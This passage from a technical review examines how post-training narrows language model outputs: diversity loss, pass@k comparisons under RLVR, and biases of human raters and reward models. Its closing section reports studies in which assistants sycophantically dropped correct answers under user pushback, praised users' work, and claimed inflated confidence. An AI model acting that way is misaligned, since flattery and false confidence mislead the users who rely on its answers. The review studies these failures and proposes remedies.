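Studies of other models also find narrowing. West and Potts (2025) found that base models produce more diverse outputs than aligned ones. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found highly similar outputs across many model families and sizes.

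Model families repeat some of the same words, but not all. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) generated 1.1 million poems with 16 models. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. But Google's Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of theirs, while no other model used it in more than 2%. All the models also had large vocabularies that they rarely used. Matthews and Hamilton tested only finished models, so their results don't show which part of training caused the repetition.

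### Removing errors and losing correct answers

Karouzos and colleagues compared the average distance over all responses with the average over only the correct ones, to distinguish removing errors from losing correct alternatives.

Suppose a base model answers a question 16 times, giving the same correct answer 8 times and 8 different wrong answers, and any two different answers are 0.6 apart. The average distance over all pairs is 0.46. If training makes the model give the correct answer every time, that average falls to zero. The average among correct answers was already zero, so the entire loss of diversity comes from removing errors. In cases where the correct answers vary before training, a fall in the average distance among them means the model has become less varied even when it is right.

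The table shows the results of this method for the final Instruct model. The last column is the fall among correct answers divided by the fall among all answers.

| Task | Distance, all answers | Distance, correct answers | Share of the fall that persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions a program can check) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
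| MBPP (programming) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

Karouzos and colleagues report that 83% of the fall persists among correct answers on IFEval and less than 10% on HumanEval. They also describe 38% of the fall on MBPP as genuine narrowing, but their own averages give 62% for Instruct and 65% for Think. The 38% may instead be the share due to removing errors.

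The contrast between IFEval and HumanEval makes sense. An instruction to write fewer than 100 words about a city has many acceptable responses, so a model can lose much of its variety without becoming more accurate. On HumanEval, the base model usually failed, and most of its variety came from failing in different ways.

The HumanEval figure, however, could miss some narrowing among correct answers. Measuring the distance among correct answers requires at least two for the same problem, and fewer than one in five of the base model's attempts succeeded. The base model's average therefore comes from a small set of problems, probably easy ones with less room for variety. A comparison of program structure supports the general pattern but has the same weakness. The average difference between correct programs was 0.59 in both the base model and the final Instruct model on HumanEval, but fell from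 0.93 to 0.69 on MBPP.

Narrowing also reduces what users gain by asking the same question repeatedly. On GSM8K, the base model's accuracy rose from 56% with one answer to 80% with a majority vote among 16 answers. The final Think model was right 93% of the time with one answer, and voting added only 0.4 percentage points. All the models found the right answer at least once in 16 attempts on about 94% to 97% of the problems. Training therefore mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes.

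A fair measure of useful variety has to account for this gain in reliability. Shypula and colleagues (2025) found that preference-tuned models have more diversity among high-quality outputs. A base model may produce many different responses, but if most are poor, it may offer fewer good alternatives than a model with less varied output.

### When the most common answer is false

On TruthfulQA, narrowing did not make the models more accurate. The table gives the results of Karouzos and colleagues for four models.

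| Model | Diversity left | One answer correct | Majority answer correct | At least one of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 100% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 28.5% |
| Think | 21% | 8.6% | 6.9% | 19.3% |
| Instruct | 33% | 8.1% | 8.0% | 19.6% |
| RL-Zero-Code | 99% | 12.2% | 8.2% | 30.6% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the failure of majority voting to the popularity of the misconceptions. If a model gives a misconception 60% of the time and the correct answer 25% of the time, a vote among many samples will almost always pick the misconception, so voting is less accurate than taking a single answer. Voting helps on most mathematics problems because wrong answers vary and the correct answer is the most common.

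They also conclude that diversity collapse amplifies the error. The voting results offer little support for this. Voting also hurt the base model, and it hurt RL-Zero-Code most, even though that model had kept nearly all its diversity.

The last column is better evidence of harm. The base model gave a correct answer at least once in 16 attempts on 28.5% of questions, but the final Think and Instruct models did so on only about 19%. Some correct answers had become too rare to appear in the 16 attempts, and the models had not become more accurate on single answers to compensate.

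Every model scores low, so strict grading may account for some of the errors. If so, some of the majority answers marked wrong might not be misconceptions. The results still show that a model can lose most of its variety, as measured by embeddings, without becoming more truthful.

### Reinforcement learning without the earlier stages

The RL-Zero models kept an average of 93% of the base model's diversity, but they also changed less in other ways, so this may not mean that reinforcement learning causes little narrowing. Their accuracy on GSM8K was between 50% and 61%, close to the base model's 56% and far below the Think model's 93%. An AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. They trained on roughly 105,000 prompts each, whereas Think and Instruct had gone through SFT on millions of examples before reinforcement learning.

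The type of reward made some difference. Karouzos and colleagues found that a model rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity, while one rewarded for code that passed tests kept 88%. They suggest that stricter rewards narrow a model's outputs more. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from a few training runs that used different problems as well as different rewards.

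One RL-Zero model was trained for longer on code and improved greatly, reaching 66% on HumanEval. Its average distance was slightly higher than the base model's over all HumanEval answers (0.44 compared with 0.41) but lower among correct answers (0.07 compared with 0.12), so a measurement over all answers would miss the apparent narrowing. The two models may have solved different sets of problems, which could affect this comparison. Still, the drop is in the direction the sampling theory predicts, because ordinary policy-gradient updates favor correct answers that are already common.

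### How training examples set the level of diversity

The two SFT rounds in Olmo 3 suggest that imitation brings the variety of a model's outputs closer to that of its training examples. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found further evidence for this in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*. They compared base Qwen2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion with their officially released instruction-tuned versions. Each model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another model then labelled features such as the genre, location and main character's name, and the researchers calculated the entropy of these labels.

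Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but the reverse was true of instruction-tuned models, possibly because larger models copy a narrow set of examples more closely. The released models had training beyond SFT, so Springer and colleagues also ran their own SFT experiments. Models that fitted the SFT data more closely gave less varied responses, and adding more SFT examples reduced variety further.

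Their remedy separates what a response is about from how the model writes it. During pretraining, they attached short labels to documents, such as the topic and the people involved. During SFT, the model learned to write responses that matched given labels, but training did not directly adjust how it chose the labels. To answer a new prompt, the model first generates labels and then a response based on them. In the story test, this closed about 85% of the diversity gap between a 2.5-billion-parameter model and its base model. The result supports the idea that ordinary SFT narrows a model's outputs partly by teaching it which subjects to choose.

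The comparisons so far have used the base model as the standard, but a base model can also be more varied than people are. Skobelev and colleagues used human responses as the standard. They calculated the probability that two independent answers to the same question match, then divided the model's probability by the human one. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are more uniform than people's, and a ratio below 1 means they are more varied. For example, if people split 60 to 40 between two answers, two of them agree with probability $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. If a model splits 95 to 5, two of its answers agree with probability 0.905, which gives a ratio of 1.74.

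On questions from three large social surveys, three of four small instruction-tuned models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where the researchers measured how similar the solutions were in structure, ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were less varied than human programmers and others more varied. Fine-tuning on human responses moved the ratios closer to 1 from both directions.

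Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the two agreement probabilities can't differ by more than $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)}$, where $p$ is the human distribution and $q$ the model's. If the divergence is 0.01, for example, the difference is at most 0.1. A model that closely matches the human distribution must therefore have a similar level of variety. The experiments don't measure the effect of instruction tuning, because the starting models had already gone through it, but they do show that learning from examples doesn't necessarily make a model less varied.

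### Whether users can still get the other answers

A narrow default matters less if users can ask for something different. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether users can do this, using questions about everyday decisions that had two reasonable answers, each reflecting a different cultural value. One set contrasted individual choice with loyalty to a group. The researchers trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favor one side or the other.

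With SFT, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. As training continued, they became worse at following explicit instructions to answer from the opposing side, even on topics the researchers had left out of training. The researchers found the same pattern when they trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO and Llama 3.1 with RLHF, and a weaker KL penalty made this decline larger.

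In most of these failures, the models also could not tell which answer matched the requested view. Further training on identification questions restored much of the lost ability and mostly left the default preference in place. The model may have relearned the distinction or regained access to something it had never fully lost. When models answered in their own words, the loss appeared later, and some could still argue for a view they no longer chose in multiple-choice questions.

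Dierking and colleagues deliberately used one-sided training, so their results don't measure how much of this ability released models have lost. But they show that a narrow default and difficulty in producing other views can develop together. Springer and colleagues found a milder limit in released models. Asking for several different stories in one conversation increased variety, but not to the base model's level.

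Karouzos and colleagues tried to recover variety by stopping the Think models from writing out their reasoning. On GSM8K, this left diversity almost unchanged and reduced accuracy from 93% to 75%. They conclude that the narrowing is in the model itself and that skipping the reasoning doesn't restore diversity on any task, but their summarization results contradict the second claim. The average distance rose from 0.16 to 0.32 for summaries of Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.35, and from 0.09 to 0.22 for summaries of one set of news articles. An AI judge rated the new summaries much lower, though, so some of the added variety probably came from mistakes.

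### Data and method change together

The Olmo 3 comparison can't separate the effect of a training method from the effect of the data used with it. Think and Instruct differed in their SFT examples, the sources of those examples, their preference pairs and the checkpoint at which SFT began. Karouzos and colleagues write in their abstract that data composition determines the collapse, but the evidence shows only that diversity and data changed together. To test their explanation, researchers could train two copies of one checkpoint on the same prompts and number of examples, one with answers from two models and the other with answers from ten.

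The effect of a later stage also depends on the stages before it. In Think, DPO caused a 4% loss in a model that SFT had already narrowed, so this figure doesn't predict what DPO would do to a base model. Released checkpoints also usually come from a single training run, so the results don't show how much they would vary if developers repeated the training.

Prompt format may explain part of the difference in some comparisons. Chat models usually receive text in a template that marks the user's and assistant's turns, while base models often receive plain text. Yun, An and colleagues report in *The Price of Format* that these markers reduce output variety, even at high temperatures. If researchers use a template for only one of the two models, they change the input as well as the training.

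Finally, Karouzos and colleagues found that text from the Instruct SFT data covered 30% of the HumanEval test material, so some of the similar answers on that test could come from memorization. They found no overlap for TruthfulQA and very little for GSM8K, where diversity also fell sharply, so memorization can't explain all of the narrowing.

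## Repeated-sampling tests of models trained on checkable answers

RLVR raises the share of problems that a model solves on its first attempt, but researchers disagree about why. Training may let the model produce correct answers that it couldn't produce before, or it may only raise the probability of correct answers that it already produced occasionally. To test this, researchers compare the base model and the trained model at one attempt per problem and then at hundreds or thousands. If the base model catches up, training has mostly made correct answers the model could already produce more likely.

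Suppose a base model has a 0.1 chance of solving each test problem on each attempt. Its pass@1 is 0.10 and its pass@32 is $1 - 0.9^{32} \approx 0.97$. After training, the model has a 0.9 chance per attempt of solving 60% of the problems and never solves the other 40%. Its pass@1 rises to 0.54, but its pass@32 falls to 0.60. The trained model scores higher with up to eight attempts, and the base model scores higher with nine or more.

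In practice, researchers draw $n$ answers per problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of $k$ answers includes at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With 2 correct answers among 128, for example, the estimated pass@32 is 44%.

### Where the base models catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison on mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, along with versions that other developers had trained with RLVR. They drew 128 answers per problem on most tests and 1,024 on two small sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

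The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the base models usually caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then moved ahead. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from the competition set Omni-MATH and tracked its scores on problems left out of training.

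| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

On Omni-MATH, the first 150 training steps raised pass@1 by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by 0.8. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. How much pass@256 falls therefore depends heavily on when developers stop training. Yue and colleagues write that base models consistently outperform trained ones at large $k$, but when they compared six training algorithms, all six produced models with a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on MATH500, and three did on the Omni-MATH test problems.

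Part of the rise in pass@1 probably comes from better formatting. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples in the prompt, and the models often produced unformatted or nonsensical responses. Training that removes such responses raises pass@1 without adding mathematical ability.

Lists of the problems each model solved give detail that the averages omit. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model failed four that the base model had solved and solved one that the base model had not. Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that all the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model. Their direct evidence is thin, since they measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained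 model's responses on only two problems.

Lower entropy explains only part of the lost coverage. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. A small KL penalty kept pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse. By contrast, a model trained on solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every $k$.

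### Lucky guesses

A high pass@k can also come from luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would get about 64% of the problems right within 1,024 attempts at each.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection. The base models also caught up in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to produce a program that passes every unit test. For mathematics, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. Each model had 25 such problems on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25, and the trained model for 23. On AIME 2024, after the researchers removed problems that are easy to guess, the base model had at least one sound solution for five out of six problems and the trained model for four out of six.

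Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They used a measure called CoT-pass@k, which counts an attempt only if both the chain of thought (CoT, the reasoning a model writes before its answer) and the final answer are correct. Another language model checked each chain several times, and the researchers reported results under three rules, which required at least one, most or all of the checks to approve the reasoning.

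They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RLVR-trained version. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-pass@k for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every $k$ up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

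These results show that guesses can inflate a base model's score, but the results depend on an AI judge that sometimes gives inconsistent verdicts. Wen and colleagues also require complete reasoning, so the judge may reject a valid solution that skips steps. That would lower base models' scores if they write less thorough solutions. The hand checks by Yue and colleagues avoid this issue but cover very few difficult problems.

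Wen and colleagues also give a proof that GRPO favors sound reasoning whenever sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Suppose sound reasoning succeeds 90% of the time, flawed reasoning succeeds 20% of the time, and 30% of attempts are sound. The average reward is 0.41, so sound attempts average 0.49 above that and flawed ones 0.21 below. But a flawed attempt that reaches the right answer still scores 0.59 above the average, so training reinforces it. In their own training run, many correct answers to the easier training questions still came with flawed reasoning after 180 steps.

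*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) suggests measuring reliability instead, using Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves with a success rate of at least τ. In the opening example, the base model covers every problem at τ = 0.05 and none at τ = 0.5, while the trained model covers 60% at both. Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, and at $k = 256$ half the weight falls on success rates below 0.3%. A model's lead at that $k$ may therefore come from problems it almost never solves.

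### Longer training on more varied tasks

Another reply is that the tested models hadn't trained for long enough or on enough kinds of task. ProRL trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for thousands of steps on mathematics, programming, logic puzzles and other tasks. It used a KL penalty but periodically replaced the reference model with a newer copy, so the penalty didn't tie the model to its starting point. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL found new reasoning patterns but also reported some loss in pass@k.

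Wu and colleagues tested ProRL question by question, with up to 16,384 attempts on some puzzles. The second version solved 93% of the questions that its starting model solved. It failed on the other 175, and solved 48 that the starting model never did. Of those 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics, which fits the argument that varied tasks leave more room for improvement. But losses also outnumbered gains outside mathematics, by 113 to 39.

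Results on the puzzles varied greatly by task. On hard graph-coloring problems, ProRL's first version succeeded on 96% of first attempts, compared with 12% for the starting model, and both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task called leg counting, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and the starting model scored 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the starting model scored 40%. On three other puzzles, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested.

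*BroRL* (2025) reports that ProRL's average mathematics score levelled off after about 3,000 training steps, and that further training raised it only from 61.69 to 62.02. Continuing with 512 answers per prompt instead of 16 raised the programming score by 1.48 points, twice the gain from continuing with 16. These average scores don't show whether the model could solve a wider range of problems.

### Gains that the average conceals

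Pass@k can fall even when a model learns to solve new problems, if it loses the ability to solve a larger number of others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, while a growing number of other problems became unsolvable. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

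Chen and colleagues blame continued training on problems that the model can already solve. A model that solves a problem one time in eight will almost certainly solve it within 256 attempts, so more training on that problem can't noticeably raise pass@256. But the training can still concentrate the output distribution and make rarer solutions to other problems less likely. When they trained only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

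Ordinary GRPO gets no training signal from a group of eight wrong answers, so Chen and colleagues gave every wrong answer a reward of −1 and didn't subtract the group's average. Each update then makes the sampled wrong answers less likely, which moves probability to other answers, possibly including a correct one. Their full method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), concentrates updates on problems where few of the eight answers are correct.

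| Model | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 64.5 | 96.2 | 7.4 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 77.5 | 93.0 | 10.8 | 46.7 |
| BBG | 75.6 | 96.6 | 9.9 | 63.3 |

BBG improved pass@1 less than GRPO did, but it kept or increased the base model's coverage. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a ten-point gain on it amounts to three problems.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) recommends nearly the opposite. Its method applies GRPO to a problem only if the base model solves it at least once in eight attempts. On other problems, it uses a KL penalty to keep the model close to the base model. Zhou reports better pass@1 and coverage than ordinary GRPO across three training runs. The two results are compatible if most of the damage to hard problems is a side effect of training on easier ones. In that case, BBG removes many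 of the updates that cause the damage, and Zhou's penalty counteracts it.

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, argues that some loss is unavoidable. His theory treats a model as choosing among strategies with the same probabilities on every problem. Suppose algebra solves 70% of problems, geometry solves only the other 30%, and the model uses each half of the time. Shifting to 90% algebra raises pass@1 from 50% to 66% and lowers pass@8 from 99.6% to 87%. Liu proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any gain in pass@1 must make at least one problem harder for the model to solve.

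The proof assumes that the model uses the same mixture for every problem. A model that learned to use geometry on geometry problems and algebra on the rest could improve on all of them, and Liu's theory allows this exception. BBG matched or beat its base model at every $k$ tested on four benchmarks. This shows that developers can avoid the loss over the range that most tests cover, but it doesn't refute the theorem, because a crossover could come after 256 attempts.

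Making existing skills more reliable can also let a model find solutions it almost never found before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long solution is the product of the chances of completing each step. If each of ten steps succeeds 40% of the time, the whole solution succeeds about once in 10,000 attempts, and 256 attempts have only a 3% chance of finding it. Raising each step to 90% gives a 35% chance on the first attempt. The model can then solve a problem that would probably have been recorded as unsolvable in the earlier test, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

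Training expands coverage more clearly when the model gets outside help. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B on 90 AIME problems. Ordinary GRPO raised pass@256 from 57.8% to 60.0%, a difference of two problems. A curriculum that used a teacher's guidance on problems the model couldn't solve raised it to 70.0%.

RLVR can therefore add correct answers, but the usual recipes mostly make correct answers the model could already produce more likely, and often lose some of the rare ones. The evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, mainly in mathematics, so this conclusion may not hold for much larger models trained on more varied tasks.

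### Rewarding pass@k directly

Developers can also train for at least one success in $k$ attempts (pass@k). If $p$ is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, a small increase in $p$ raises pass@k by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ times that increase. With $k = 8$, this factor is 3.8 for a problem the model solves 10% of the time and 0.06 for one it solves half the time. Training on pass@k therefore puts much more weight on hard problems than ordinary training does.

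*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) derives this weight as the chance that the other $k-1$ samples all fail, and estimates it from the sampled answers. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) transforms the rewards so that any policy-gradient algorithm can use the objective. The simplest version in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) splits the samples into groups of $k$ and rewards a group if it contains a correct answer. Wrong answers in that group are therefore rewarded too, which weakens the pressure to repeat one safe solution. The model still learns nothing if every sample fails.

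This objective suits programming, where software can run several candidates and keep one that passes its tests, much better than it suits factual questions. Suppose that on some type of question a model's first choice is right 70% of the time and its second choice is right the other 30%. Always giving the first choice yields 70% accuracy at any $k$. Pass@2 is highest, at 79%, when the model gives its first choice only 70% of the time, but the accuracy of a single answer then falls to 58%. Rewarding pass@2 would therefore teach the model to give users its second choice 30% of the time, even though that choice is probably wrong.

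### Short factual answers

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, applied the repeated-sampling test to facts. They trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer short questions without written reasoning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They removed test questions about the same facts as the training questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, accuracy rose from 21–30% to 34–46%. On PopQA, accuracy rose by five to eight points, whereas mathematics training had left it unchanged in Tülu 3.

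The trained models often did as well with one or two attempts as the original models did with 16 or 32, but the gap narrowed considerably by 256 attempts. Yang and colleagues conclude that training makes stored facts easier to retrieve and doesn't add new ones. The results on SimpleQA support this, since the original models answered only about 4% to 5% of questions correctly and training made almost no difference.

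After training, the models correctly answered 6% to 13% of the questions that the original model had never answered correctly in 128 attempts. This doesn't require new knowledge, because an answer that the original model gives 1% of the time has a 28% chance of never appearing in 128 samples.

Repeated sampling is a weaker test of knowledge for facts than for mathematics, because short answers are easier to guess. A model that guesses a person's birth month at random has a pass@1 of 8% and a pass@32 of 94%. A bare answer also has no reasoning to check, so CoT-pass@k can't separate knowledge from luck. The original models may therefore catch up at 256 attempts partly by guessing.

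The rise in pass@1 benefits someone who asks a factual question once, since they would never see a correct answer that first appears on the fortieth attempt. But narrowing can still hurt users on questions the model gets wrong. Someone who asks twice and gets two different dates can tell that the model is uncertain, but they lose that warning if it gives the same wrong date every time.

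## Studies of what human raters and reward models prefer

Developers can't automatically check the answers to most requests, so they rely on human raters and reward models. Raters usually prefer accurate answers to ones with errors they notice. They also tend to prefer agreement, confidence and familiar wording, which a false answer can have as easily as a true one.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means agreeing with what a user believes or wants to hear at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, in Llama 2.

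To find out whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers analyzed 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 compared each pair of responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A logistic regression used these labels to predict which response the crowdworker had chosen. It was correct for 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

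Matching the user's views was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which response won, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, but at $\beta = 0.2$ even a 56% preference for agreement would multiply the odds of an agreeing response by 3.3 at the optimum. GPT-4 judged which responses were truthful, and it may have labelled some plausible falsehoods as true.

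Sharma and colleagues also tested how reliably raters prefer a correction to a persuasive falsehood. They collected 266 misconceptions and, for each, wrote a prompt in which a user states the misconception and asks for a comment. One reply agreed convincingly, and the other corrected the user and explained why. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably for misconceptions that Claude 2 rated as more likely to be true. The crowdworkers probably made mistakes because they couldn't tell which reply was right, since they were rating replies to someone else and weren't being flattered themselves.

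The reward model used to train Claude 2 similarly preferred the agreeing reply to a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually preferred a correction that came with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose agreement 45% of the time. The 95% figure therefore probably reflects a preference for fuller answers as well as for agreement. The test was also deliberately severe, because the researchers had picked each agreeing reply from 4,096 attempts using another reward model.

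Training with a reward model that sometimes scores agreement higher doesn't always make a language model more sycophantic. Using Claude 2's reward model to select the best of up to 32 responses made the output less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work that the user liked. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training probably contributed.

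In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model families. Base models rarely dropped an answer because the user objected, but every post-trained checkpoint did so to some extent. Some of these post-trained checkpoints had been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) but not yet preference training, so raters' preferences can't be the only cause of this behavior.

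### Assertive prose and stated confidence

Raters also give less weight to factual errors than to more obvious faults. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in 900 texts, such as news summaries and product descriptions, and a second group to rate the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most. Factual errors and distortions of the source text lowered it much less.

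Crowdworkers' general impression of a text also influenced their judgement of its facts. As an attention check, the researchers included some responses written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors in them, although the instructions said to judge facts without regard to the prompt.

A second experiment varied the tone. The researchers used hidden instructions to have the models write either authoritatively or cautiously, and checked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rates. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the text was assertive. They also reported more errors in cautious text than in ordinary text, although the researchers had found fewer in the cautious text. The researchers knew what they were testing when they checked the sample, so their labels aren't an independent standard. But such a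 tone effect would be a serious problem for training, since a model can change its tone much more easily than it can learn new facts.

Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between the assertiveness of answers and their rated overall quality. The correlation doesn't show that raters reward assertiveness for its own sake, because good answers may just tend to sound more assertive. They also found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same rated quality. They call this evidence preliminary because the two models differ in many other ways.

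Reward models have a related bias toward responses that state high confidence as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of responses from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and added a random confidence score to each response. In some comparisons, the two responses were identical except that one claimed a confidence of 7 to 10 out of 10 and the other 0 to 3. Reward models consistently scored the confident version higher, whether RewardBench lists the response as good or bad. When the researchers gave the good response low confidence and the bad one high confidence, the models scored the bad one higher much more often than before.

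Raters may not be the direct source of this bias. Leng and colleagues point out that preference datasets generally don't include explicit confidence scores, so the reward models must have generalized from something else. They may have picked up raters' preference for assertive prose, or they may treat "Confidence: 9" as a high mark for the answer. Either way, training on such a reward would teach a model to claim high confidence whether or not it was right. In the two pairs of models that Leng and colleagues compared before and after preference training, the trained versions gave mostly high confidence scores and the earlier versions gave a wider range, which fits this prediction.

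The researchers tested two remedies. The first trains the reward model further, so that it gives higher scores to high confidence on responses that raters chose and to low confidence on those they rejected. The second leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts its scores during training. It removes the stated confidence, scores the answer, and compares the score with a running average. An answer that scores one point above the average gains another point if the stated confidence was full and loses a point if it was zero. These adjustments reverse for an answer one point below the average.

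Both methods reduced calibration error without a general loss of accuracy. On GSM8K, for example, the first lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's calibration error by 6.4 points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points, compared with ordinary RLHF. Neither method uses the correct answers, so if raters prefer a popular misconception, the first method trains the reward model to favor stating it with high confidence. The second compares scores across prompts, although under the Bradley-Terry formula only differences between responses to the same prompt are meaningful. These tests used small open models from 2024 or earlier, so they don't show how strong the bias is in current reward models.

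### Familiar wording

A preference for familiar text would narrow a model's outputs even if raters otherwise judged quality perfectly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this preference "typicality bias" in *Verbalized Sampling*. They base the idea on psychological research suggesting that people like text that is easy to process and believe it more readily.

To measure the bias, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters score each response separately for correctness and helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, then measured how probable each response was under two large base models. Raters tended to find the more probable response more helpful. The researchers described this with the formula

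$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y),$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the response's real quality and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other, both clearly above zero.

Putting this reward into the formula for the RLHF optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}.$$

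The probability ratio between two equally good responses is now raised to the power $1 + \alpha/\beta$ instead of staying fixed. If one response starts out three times as likely as another and $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, it ends up nine times as likely. Typicality bias can therefore cause the narrowing among equally good answers that the objective alone doesn't explain.

Typicality bias could also reduce accuracy. In the earlier four-answer example, the falsehood (40%) was more common than either correct answer (30% and 10%). If raters reject the nonsense but can't tell which of the other three answers are true, training without typicality bias leaves the model right half the time. With the bias, if $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the falsehood rises to 62% and accuracy falls to 38%, because the most familiar answer is false.

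The size of the effect in real training is less certain. The researchers estimated $\alpha$ on a different scale from the formula, using probability per token rather than the probability of the whole response. If raters respond to the average per token, then for responses of 100 tokens the exponent is only about 1.06 at $\beta = 0.1$, which would hardly narrow the output, but 6.7 at $\beta = 0.001$. Probable text may also be clearer or better organized, which would make it more helpful for reasons other than familiarity.

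SFT removed most of the variety in the Olmo 3 Think models before preference training began, so *Verbalized Sampling* goes too far in describing mode collapse as "an inherent property of preference data itself". But as Skobelev and colleagues point out, a larger dataset wouldn't remove raters' bias toward conventional text, since a reward model fitted perfectly to their preferences would reproduce it.

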